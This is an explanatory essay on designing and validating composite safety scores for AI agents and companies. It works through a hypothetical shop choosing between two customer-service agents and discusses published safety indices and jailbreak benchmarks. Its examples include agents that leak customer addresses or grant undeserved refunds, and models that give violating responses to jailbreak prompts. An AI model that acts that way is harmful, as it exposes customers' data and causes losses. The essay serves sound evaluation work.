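A geometric mean limits how much high scores can make up for a low one. To calculate it for five domains, the auditor multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. In the country example, it gives 2.14 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one. Agent A gets about 0.75 and Agent B gets 0.80. Even with perfect scores in its four good domains, A would reach only 0.79.

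| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.82 | 0.80 | A |
| Average with 30% weight on customer data | 0.76 | 0.80 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |
| Lowest value | 0.30 | 0.80 | B |
| Number of domains won | 4 | 1 | A |

The geometric mean also gives A's vendor a better reason to fix the leaks. Under the plain average, raising any domain's score by 0.05 adds 0.01 to the combined score, so the vendor will work on whichever domain is cheapest to improve. Under the geometric mean, the same improvement adds about 0.024 in customer data and 0.008 in one of the strong domains. But high scores can still partly make up for a low one, and A would narrowly beat an agent that scored 0.75 in everything. Another, more technical problem is that a single score of 0 makes the whole result 0, however high the others are.

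Using the lowest domain score as the overall score prevents high scores from offsetting a low one, but it ignores most of the evidence. An agent that scored 0.30 in all five domains would tie with A, whose lowest score is also 0.30. Measurement error also tends to make the lowest score too low. If an agent's true score were 0.80 in every domain and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05, the lowest of the five measurements would average about 0.74, and adding more domains would reduce that average further.

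The last rule in the table belongs to a family that the OECD recommends when one goal shouldn't compensate for another. It counts the domains in which each agent beats the other and ignores the size of the gap. A huge success in one domain therefore can't outweigh everything else, but neither can a huge failure, which is why A wins by four domains to one. B could win only if customer data had more than half of the total weight, which the OECD advises against because a single indicator would then decide every comparison. With three or more agents, this rule can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

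### Critical floors

All of these rules are broader than Larkfield's objection to A. The shop accepts uneven performance as long as the agent protects customer data. The auditor could therefore set a critical floor, requiring at least 0.50 for customer data, which on Larkfield's scale means a leak rate of no more than 1%. A would fail whatever its average, and B would pass with 0.80.

Larkfield can average scores as usual for agents above the floor. An agent with 0.51 for customer data and 0.95 elsewhere would pass and, with an average of 0.86, beat B. If that bothers Larkfield, it can raise the floor or also give customer data more weight. More weight makes even a small decline in the customer data score lower the average further, while the floor rejects any agent that scores below it, however well the agent does elsewhere.

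Floors work best when there are few of them. Suppose an auditor sets one for each of 20 indicators, and testing noise makes a sound agent miss any given floor 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, about a third of sound agents will miss at least one. Auditors should therefore keep floors for faults that nobody would accept in exchange for good results elsewhere. A later section on pass marks covers how high to set them.

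### Three published indices

Three recent indices rate AI companies with very different methods. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the *AI Safety Index* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, rates the documents in which companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which measures how much the people affected by AI can influence how companies build and use it.

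| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Mushkani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Published safety frameworks only | Public documents and outside evaluations, up to September 2025 |
| Indicators | 37 in six domains | 65 in four domains | Four domains |
| Weights | Reviewers' discretion within a domain; domains equal | Fixed for every criterion; domains equal | Equal |
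| Missing evidence | Reviewers decide | Scores 0 | Scored three ways, with the share of known indicators |
| Who judges | Seven outside experts | SaferAI researchers | Coders with a public rulebook |
| Results | F to C+ | 8% to 34% | 0.12 to 0.32 |

### The AI Safety Index

For each edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on every company and send it to the reviewers. Each reviewer gives a letter grade for each domain within their expertise, following a written scale of absolute standards. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domains. These are the grades from July 2026:

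| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
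| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Letter grades make small differences look bigger than they are. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though one sentence of the report gives it a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so readers will see a decline. Some of that decline could come from changes in the index, which gained a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

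A company can offset a low grade in one domain with higher grades in others, without limit. Anthropic needs another 0.04 for a B- overall, which it could get by raising its information sharing grade by 0.24, less than one step on the letter scale. It could do this without improving its grade in existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. If the institute used the lowest domain grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail.

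Averaging by domain also affects how much each indicator counts. Information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four. If a reviewer gave equal weight to the indicators within each domain, each safety framework indicator would count for about 4.2% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator for about 1.7%. Nobody outside the panel knows the actual weights, because reviewers choose their own and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

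This discretion lets reviewers respond to things a formula would miss. Several objected in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain dangers. A reviewer who thinks such a promise is essential can lower the grade for safety frameworks as far as they like. But two reviewers may give different grades because they value different things, and averaging the grades hides the disagreement. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency.

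Reviewers also have to interpret missing information, and the institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. Answering is itself an indicator, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit and also misses the chance to describe its work.

### The rating of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues left much less to discretion. They compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they chose one of seven scores (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%), depending on how fully the framework covered it. Saying that the company "will" do something scored higher than saying it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored three domains, another scored governance, and two more then checked the scores for consistency. They published a quotation and a reason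 for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgment it disputes.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. Each percentage measures how much of a demanding list of criteria a company's framework covered, not how safe the company is. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would score a little over 50%, so companies could close much of the gap using existing practices. They could gain the most this way in governance, where the median was 20% and the best combined score was 75%.

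The fixed weights are public, so readers can calculate how much each criterion affects the total. One criterion is whether a company will stop development if it can't achieve the safeguards it has set for a given level of danger. Multiplying the weights at each level gives this criterion about 3.3% of the total, so a company that deleted such a promise would lose at most about three points. The search for previously unknown risks counts for 5%, so even a complete failure there would lower the overall score by at most five points. No company scored above 10% on it. Neither criterion has a critical floor.

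For some goals, Stelling and colleagues deliberately let a strong result make up for a weak one by accepting alternative routes and taking the higher score. For example, a company can show for itself that its security measures are sufficient, or it can have an outside party verify them thoroughly. This makes sense because the two routes serve the same purpose, whereas a good whistleblowing policy doesn't replace a plan for stopping a dangerous model.

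A company scores 0 for a practice it keeps private, even if it carries out the practice well. Stelling and colleagues defend this by arguing that companies should publish these commitments. A company can also earn points for a promise it doesn't keep. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The rating of Anthropic covers a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

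### The AI Pluralism Index

Mushkani's four domains are participation in decisions, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Most indicators score 0, 0.5 or 1. Those that count something, such as the number of languages a service supports, use a logarithmic scale with diminishing returns:

*s* = log(1 + *c*) / log(1 + *c*ref), up to a maximum of 1

Here *c* is the company's count and *c*ref is the count at the 95th percentile. If *c*ref were 50 languages, a company with 6 would score about 0.5. The scale keeps one company with an enormous count from dominating, and the first few languages raise a score much more than the last few.

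The index is most useful for its treatment of missing evidence. Mushkani calculates one score that counts unknown indicators as 0, one that leaves them out, and one that counts them as 1. With unknown indicators left out, OpenAI led the pilot with 0.32 and Anthropic came second with 0.20. But coders had evidence on only about 40% of OpenAI's indicators and 28% of Anthropic's. If those shares were the same in every domain, OpenAI's score could range from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. The pilot therefore can't show which company is more pluralistic. Most indices have similar gaps, but few show readers how much those gaps could change the scores.

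Mushkani recommends that buyers use the lowest of the three scores and set minimums for the overall score, for each domain and for the share of indicators with evidence. A minimum share of indicators with evidence is a good idea for audits too, because it would stop a vendor from passing when it allowed only a few tests.

Indexes score incidents differently. Mushkani doesn't penalize a disclosed incident and gives credit for a published analysis of it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers lowered grades for harms, although they credited Alibaba Cloud with handling one incident properly. Both approaches are reasonable, since Mushkani's index measures openness to outsiders and the Institute's includes harm done. But a reader who saw only the two totals wouldn't know that the same incident had raised one and lowered the other.

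### Ratings from outside are not audits

None of these indices is an audit with inside access. The raters didn't test Larkfield-style agents for wrongful refunds, read confidential files or check payment logs. The Future of Life Institute has to assume official company reports are truthful, and it leaves out some important practices, such as investment in protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version, which raters without inside access can't do.

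eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes a similar point for business readers, advising them to use the grades to judge how vendors govern themselves and not to rank products. Larkfield can therefore learn little about its own agent from a C+ for the company that built the underlying model. Whether the grades measure even the company's conduct well is a question of validity, which the next section takes up.

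### One number or a profile

The best argument for a single score is that people use it. The OECD notes that the public often finds one score easier to interpret than many indicators, and that supporters of composite scores value the attention these scores attract. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier release of SaferAI's ratings the day after it appeared. Several hundred separate scores would have been much harder to report. Publicity can matter because, as Stelling and colleagues argue, companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

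Composite scores also help buyers. A purchasing department with thirty bids can use one to decide which five to read closely. Without one, each manager would combine the results in their head, using unwritten weights that might change from one bid to the next. If the formula is published, a losing vendor can at least challenge it.

Opponents reply that the weights are arbitrary and that the total leaves out information people need to act. In the AI Safety Index, Meta's overall grade is higher than Alibaba Cloud's, but Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms, which would matter to a buyer worried about harm to users. The people who have to fix a product need the details even more, since agent A's vendor can't tell from a score of 0.82 that it should work on leaks.

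A profile lists each result separately, so it keeps information that a single score would lose. But a vendor can advertise its best domain, and a hurried reader may look only at the first line. Readers must also judge for themselves which faults are serious, and they may know less about this than the auditor.

The two formats can work together if the profile comes first. Larkfield's auditor could list the five results with their failure rates, mark any that miss a critical floor, and calculate a composite score only for agents that clear all the floors. Agent A would then have no composite score to advertise. The report should also give the weights and scales so that another shop, such as one that sells medicines and worries more about wrong advice, can recalculate the score with its own weights.

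## Checking that the score measures safety

Larkfield is about to buy agent B because it has a composite score of 0.80. But another auditor might have graded the same conversations differently, and another formula might have put agent A well ahead. The score might also depend more on how capable the underlying model is than on how safe the agent is for customers. Four checks test for these problems.

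| Check | Method | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Several raters score the same material without seeing each other's scores | They agree little more often than chance would produce |
| Robustness | The auditor recalculates the score many times with other defensible weights, scales and rules for missing data | The order of the agents, or who passes, often changes |
| Agreement between scores | The auditor compares the score with other ratings of the same systems | The rankings differ and nobody can explain why |
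| Construct validity | The auditor tests whether the score moves with the quality it is named after | The score follows something else, such as general capability or the amount a company publishes |

A score can pass the first three checks and fail the last. Similarly, if three kitchen inspectors all hold the thermometer against the outside of the fridge, their readings will agree closely but won't show the temperature inside.

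### Do independent raters agree?

Suppose two people grade the same 500 conversations with Larkfield's agent. Each flags 25 as failures, including 10 that both flag. The graders agree on 470 of the 500, or 94%. But two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, because most conversations would get no flag from either.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

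kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.37 is poor. A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, also works for more than two raters, ordered grades and missing ratings. Krippendorff suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

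Alpha would suit the AI Safety Index because its reviewers give ordered letter grades and don't all grade every domain. But the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, so outsiders can't calculate alpha or see how much the reviewers disagreed. Mushkani describes having two coders score a sample of the evidence for each release of the AI Pluralism Index, but gives no agreement figure in the paper. Stelling and colleagues checked their scores for consistency, so there is no independent second set to compare with the first. They acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a framework "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion, a difference of 25 percentage points on their scale.

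The missing figures matter most when companies' scores are close. In July 2026 Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. If five reviewers grade a domain and one changes a grade by one step, usually 0.3 points, the company's overall score moves by 0.01. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without identifying its reviewers.

Its written comments do reveal one disagreement, in the governance domain. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A written rule on missing evidence would probably settle this. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of experts who rated the safety of AI in mental health. Their disagreement was structural, so adding more experts would not have helped, and averaging their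 scores produced answers that matched no expert's idea of a good response.

Reviewers could also disagree about how to grade a broken promise to pause AI development. If half of a panel would give the company an F for it and the other half would still give the company a B, the average is a D+, which no reviewer gave. Publishing the two groups' grades separately would give readers more information.

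High agreement can also mislead if the raters share an outlook. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Stuart Russell, who has served on the panel for several editions, said in 2025 that people would inevitably lose control of the superintelligent systems companies are trying to build. He may be right, and a panel with no one worried about these dangers would lack much of the relevant expertise. But reviewers who already hold this view could agree on a low grade for existential safety without judging the evidence independently. Adding two or three qualified skeptics would make agreement in that domain more informative.

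### Recalculating the score with other choices

The previous section changed one choice at a time and found that agent A's lead over agent B depended on the weights and the scale. A robustness analysis changes several choices at once. Larkfield's auditor could run one in a spreadsheet:

1. List the choices that another reasonable auditor might have made differently, and set a range for each before calculating anything. Here, the weights of the five domains can take any values that add up to 100%, and the leak rate that scores 0 can be anywhere from 1% to 5%.
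2. Pick a random value for each choice. For the weights, take five random numbers between 0 and 1, calculate the negative logarithm of each, and divide each result by their total. This makes every way of dividing the 100% equally likely.
3. Recalculate both agents' scores, and record which comes first and which reach the pass mark.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and report the shares.
5. Run it again with one choice held fixed, to see which choice causes most of the changes.

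With the failure rates from the previous section and an illustrative pass mark of 0.75, the shares are approximately:

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Comes first, using a plain average | 75% | 25% |
| Comes first, using a geometric mean | 61% | 39% |
| Passes, using a plain average | 87% | 98% |

Agent A wins more often, but Agent B passes more reliably because its scores are similar in every domain, so changing the weights hardly affects its result. Whether A passes depends on how much weight the auditor gives to customer data. An auditor who reported only the winner would leave out this difference in reliability.

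These figures treat the failure rates as exact. If each rate came from 500 conversations, then A leaked data in seven of them and B in two. Another 500 conversations each could easily give different numbers. A fuller analysis would also draw each failure rate from the range consistent with the test results.

Missing results need more care. If A's vendor refused the test for leaks and the auditor drew the missing score at random between 0 and 1, A would beat B in 80% of the runs with equal weights. But drawing at random treats a refusal as equally likely to hide a good result or a bad one. That is generous to the vendor, so the auditor should also show the result with the refusal scored as 0.

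Readers can do part of this analysis on the AI Safety Index from its published grades. In July 2026 Google DeepMind had a higher letter grade than Meta in all six domains, so no set of weights can put Meta ahead of it. Alibaba Cloud had a higher grade than Meta only for current harms, which counts for 17% of the total. Meta's lead over Alibaba Cloud is fairly robust, because if the other domains kept equal shares of the rest, current harms would have to count for somewhere between 38% and 49% before Alibaba Cloud overtook Meta. The letter grades are too coarse to give an exact figure.

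The ranking below Meta is less stable. Without the current harms domain, xAI's average would be between about 0.64 and 0.78, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. So xAI might move up from seventh place overall to fifth. Mushkani also proposes leaving out one domain at a time and measuring how much the ranking changes, but the paper gives no results for this test either.

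### Comparing rankings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of companies that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1.

Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions from the Future of Life Institute, which makes 28 pairs. Five pairs changed order between the two editions, for a tau of 0.64. All five changes were among the five lowest-ranked companies, which form only ten pairs, so the tau for that group is 0. The December ranking of these companies did not help predict their order in July. Their December scores were all within 0.19 points of each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places in the same order since the July 2025 edition.

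The rankings changed partly because of what companies did. Reviewers criticized xAI, which fell from fourth place, over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate sexual images of minors. But the index also changed, through the two new indicators and a panel that lost two members and gained one. The institute could separate the two effects by asking the current panel to regrade a few of the December evidence files.

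A comparison between organizations is harder because few companies appear in several ratings. Five are in both the AI Safety Index and the rating of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, frameworks only, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | C+ | 2.66 |
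| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | D+ | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | C+ | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | D+ | 0.65 |

The two organizations agree about the top two companies. Tau is 0.6 for the December edition and 0.8 for July. Five companies are too few for much confidence, since two random rankings of five would reach at least 0.6 about 12% of the time. The clearest disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues score them one percentage point apart, but note that another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

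### Why ratings disagree

Investors have faced the same problem for longer with the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that several firms give companies, which fund managers use to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of the main raters. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, so one rater could score a company highly while another rated it mediocre.

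To find out why, they sorted all the raters' indicators into one common list of categories and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope, when one rater includes a category that another leaves out, such as lobbying. This accounted for 38% of the disagreement.
- Measurement, when raters judge the same category with different indicators. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. This accounted for 56%.
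- Weights, when raters give the same category different importance. This accounted for only 6%.

Agreeing on weights would have removed very little of the disagreement among ESG raters, though people who argue about composite scores often focus on the weights.

The same method works for two auditors of one agent. Suppose the first auditor gives agent A 0.82, with a score of 0.30 for customer data and 0.95 in the other four domains. The second gives it 0.87. One can go from the first score to the second in three steps:

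| Step | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor's score | 0.82 | |
| Leave out customer data, which the second auditor didn't test (scope) | 0.95 | +0.13 |
| Use the second auditor's stricter refund test, which gives 0.75 (measurement) | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Give refunds 40% of the weight, as the second auditor does (weights) | 0.87 | −0.03 |

The scores differ by only 0.05 because the stricter test and the weights partly offset a much larger difference due to scope. How much each factor contributes can depend on the order of the steps, so an auditor should try more than one order.

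Nobody has published a full analysis of this kind for AI safety ratings, but the frameworks column in the earlier table allows a rough one. Stelling and colleagues attribute the different rankings of Meta and Google DeepMind mainly to scope, since they scored only written frameworks while other raters also considered research and model documentation. Yet the AI Safety Index grades frameworks separately, under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use. In December 2025 it gave Google DeepMind a C+ for frameworks and Meta a D+. Scope therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, unless the two teams read different versions of the documents.

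Measurement probably explains much of the rest. Stelling and colleagues deducted points for noncommittal wording, which they found more often in Google DeepMind's framework, and gave Meta credit for publishing concrete scenarios of how a model could lead to a catastrophe. The institute's reviewers were free to care less about either and to choose their own weights, so an outsider can't separate the effects of weights and measurement.

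Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which a rater's general opinion of a company influenced its scores in individual categories. This could happen in the AI Safety Index too, because the same reviewers can grade a company in several domains. Giving different domains to different reviewers would make the effect easier to detect.

Some disagreement between indices is harmless because they measure different things. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index in July 2026, but Mushkani's pilot placed it about level with Google DeepMind and slightly above Meta. A company could give affected people plenty of influence while neglecting catastrophic risks. A buyer who averaged the two indices would get a number with no clear meaning.

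### Does the score match its name?

Construct validity is how far a score measures the quality it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that presented tests for language models at leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how the articles defined the quality, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models. They warn that a weak link between the tasks and the quality can lead to unsupported claims and misguided policy. They also offer a checklist for people who design new tests.

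Their review covered individual benchmarks, but composite scores built from benchmarks have the same problem. The AI Safety Index uses four sets of benchmark results as indicators in its current harms domain. One of its reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that benchmarks miss harms such as psychosis linked to chatbots or the loss of people's ability to think independently, and says the domain probably understates total harm.

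An auditor can begin by comparing each domain's name with its indicators. Three of the four indicators in the index's governance and accountability domain concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure and mandate. A reader would also expect governance to cover matters such as who can stop a release, which the index partly covers under safety frameworks. The information sharing domain includes whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could publish everything it knows and still oppose the ban, so this indicator measures a policy position more than openness.

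Stelling and colleagues point out that a rating based on documents can give a company a high score for defining danger thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Companies can also break the promises in their documents. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where developers normally report them.

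Large companies also publish more, which can raise their scores whether or not they are safer. Stelling and colleagues limited their rating to frameworks partly for this reason. In Mushkani's pilot, OpenAI had both the highest score and evidence for the largest share of indicators. Mushkani plans to publish charts of how scores vary with that share, which would help readers judge whether the index measures pluralism or how much companies publish.

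### Comparing a score with related and unrelated measures

Psychologists have tested construct validity since the 1950s with two checks, convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same quality give similar results. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Discriminant validity means that a test doesn't simply follow some other quality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies these checks to AI, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both to 56 AI benchmarks.

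The simplest way to express these ideas mathematically is a latent factor model. It assumes that a hidden quality, such as carefulness with customer data, partly determines the results of several tests:

test result = loading × hidden quality + error

A test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on the hidden quality. If all the variables are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.8 each would have a correlation of 0.64.

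To use this method, Larkfield's auditor needs results from many agents, perhaps 50 or more, because correlations across a handful are unreliable. The auditor's leak test should correlate strongly with a second laboratory's leak test and much less with a test of polite phrasing. If the two correlations are about the same, the auditor may be measuring a general impression of quality.

Mushkani makes predictions of this sort in advance. For example, transparency scores should correlate with other transparency ratings but not match them perfectly, because a perfect match would make the new score redundant. Stating predictions in advance is good practice, but the paper doesn't report the correlations.

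### Safety or general capability?

Two safety tests can correlate because both depend on general capability, rather than because both measure safety. Suppose the tests have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. Once the auditor accounts for capability, no correlation remains, and calling both tests "safety" adds no information.

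In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem. They collected dozens of language models' results on standard capability benchmarks and combined each model's results into one capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

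Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including scores on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others, such as scores on some tests of bias, correlated much less. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues concluded that developers could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, and recommended that safety researchers focus on benchmarks that don't improve automatically with capability.

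The models in that study are old, so the correlations it found may no longer hold. The method is still useful, and an auditor could repeat it in an afternoon if test results for current models were available.

Critics can reply that some kinds of safety should improve with capability. A more capable agent will probably misstate Larkfield's return terms less often, and customers benefit from this whatever the cause. A medical chatbot that knows more medicine gives safer advice. Removing every indicator that correlates with capability would leave out some of the harms customers meet most often. It would also be odd to stop counting leaks because better models prevent them.

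Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of a score. A shop choosing an agent wants to know how often it will cause harm, and has little reason to care whether that rate reflects capability or special safety work. Someone judging whether a developer has invested in safety needs to remove the effect of capability, for example by comparing models with similar capability scores. They should also watch for risks that grow with capability, such as help with cyberattacks, because these could be missed in an average that mostly reflects a drop in everyday mistakes.

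Correlations alone can't show that a score responds to safety, so the auditor should also change the agent's safety on purpose. For example, the auditor could make a copy of Larkfield's agent that ignores the rule against disclosing addresses but is otherwise unchanged. A valid customer data score should fall sharply, while the score for return terms should stay about the same. The Simula researchers already had suitable models for this kind of test, some with the tendency to refuse harmful requests and some without it. If removing a safeguard barely changes the composite score, either the tests don't cover that safeguard or the formula gives it too little weight, and the profile of separate results will usually show which.

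## Setting the pass mark and reporting the result

Even with a valid score, Larkfield has to decide how much failure to accept. It needs a limit, which is the highest true failure rate it will tolerate, and a pass mark, which is the test result it will take as evidence that the agent is within the limit. If the shop uses the same number for both, an agent whose true failure rate is near the limit will often pass or fail by chance.

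### Where pass marks come from

Larkfield can work out a limit for wrongful refunds from the losses it can bear. Its agent has 100,000 conversations a month, and in about 2,000 of them the customer tries to get an undeserved refund. If the shop can bear 20 wrongful refunds a month, which at up to $200 each would total at most $4,000, the agent may grant refunds to no more than 1% of these customers. Anyone can check this reasoning and dispute its assumptions. The limit would need revising if, for example, a trick spread online and 10,000 people tried it, because a 1% failure rate would then mean 100 wrongful refunds instead of 20.

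The method is harder to defend for leaked addresses, because the shop would be choosing how much harm its customers should bear. Tolerable harm is also only one of five common sources of pass marks:

| Source | Example | What it can justify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | At most 20 wrongful refunds a month | Letting the agent deal with customers | Depends on estimates of harm and of how often people will try |
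| A reference system | No more wrongful refunds than the shop's human staff grant | Replacing the staff with the agent | The staff may be careless too |
| What current systems achieve | As good as the best quarter of agents on sale | Asking a vendor to match its competitors | Every agent on sale may be unsafe |
| Legal custom | A ratio that regulators already use | Treating companies alike and predictably | Somebody may have picked the number for convenience |
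| Negotiation | A failure rate in the contract between shop and vendor | Holding both sides to their agreement | Customers had no seat at the table |

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, MLCommons's family of benchmarks, combines two of these sources, since its reference systems are among the best small models currently available. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the following cut-offs for the latest jailbreak test, which applies version 1.4 of the AILuminate rules on what counts as a violating response. MLCommons gives essentially the same cut-offs for its general safety benchmark.

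| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade has an absolute threshold. The other grades use multiples of the reference rate, which are a convention that MLCommons has changed before. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes a prototype with thresholds at two and four times the reference rate. A model with 3.5 times the reference rate would have received the second-worst rating under that prototype but would receive the worst one now.

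The tests also use different references. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference for the general safety test combines the two best performers among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference for the jailbreak test is the system that ranks second on ordinary prompts among those with up to 31 billion parameters.

A "Good" therefore means that a model is about as safe as a decent small model on the hazards tested. Suppose the reference gives violating responses to 10% of prompts. A model that does so for 14% gets a Good, but that grade offers little reassurance to a shop that expects thousands of hostile messages. If a better reference with a rate of 5% replaces the old one, the same model drops to Fair without having changed. This pushes developers to improve, which is useful, but it makes grades from different years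 hard to compare. MLCommons warns that good grades do not mean a system is free of risk.

Grades can also change with the language. In English, MLCommons gave the small model Gemma 2 9B a Very Good and Mistral Large with output moderation a Good. In French, Gemma got a Good and the moderated Mistral Large got a Very Good. A French shop that chose between them using the English results would have picked the one with the lower grade in French.

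False alarms from the automated grader don't cancel out when a model's violation rate is divided by the reference's, although Maple and colleagues expect the comparison to offset some of the grader's mistakes. Suppose the reference truly violates the rules in 2% of responses and another model does so in 8%. The second model's rate is four times the reference's, so it should be rated Poor. If the grader catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses, the measured rates will be about 11.5% and 15.9%. The ratio falls to 1.4, and the model is rated Good.

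It is unclear how often the real grader raises false alarms. On responses that people had labeled, Maple and colleagues found that it missed 16.4% of the violating ones and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. MLCommons has also published a lower false-alarm rate of 29.7%. But the grader flagged only 18.65% of all responses to the jailbreak prompts, so its false-alarm rate across the whole test must be much lower than on the labeled sample. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how far off the grades are.

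The jailbreak benchmark uses too few prompts to test ordinary behavior against the absolute threshold of 0.1%. With 264 prompts, a single violation gives a rate of 0.4%, so only a model with no violations can get an Excellent. But a model with no violations on 264 prompts could still have a true rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the threshold.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is an older pass mark from US employment law. Federal agencies have used it to spot hiring methods that may discriminate. They divide the share of each group selected by the share selected in the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just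 meets the rule.

The rule is a rough guide, not the legal definition of discrimination, and it does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the result is compatible with either a large disadvantage for women or none.

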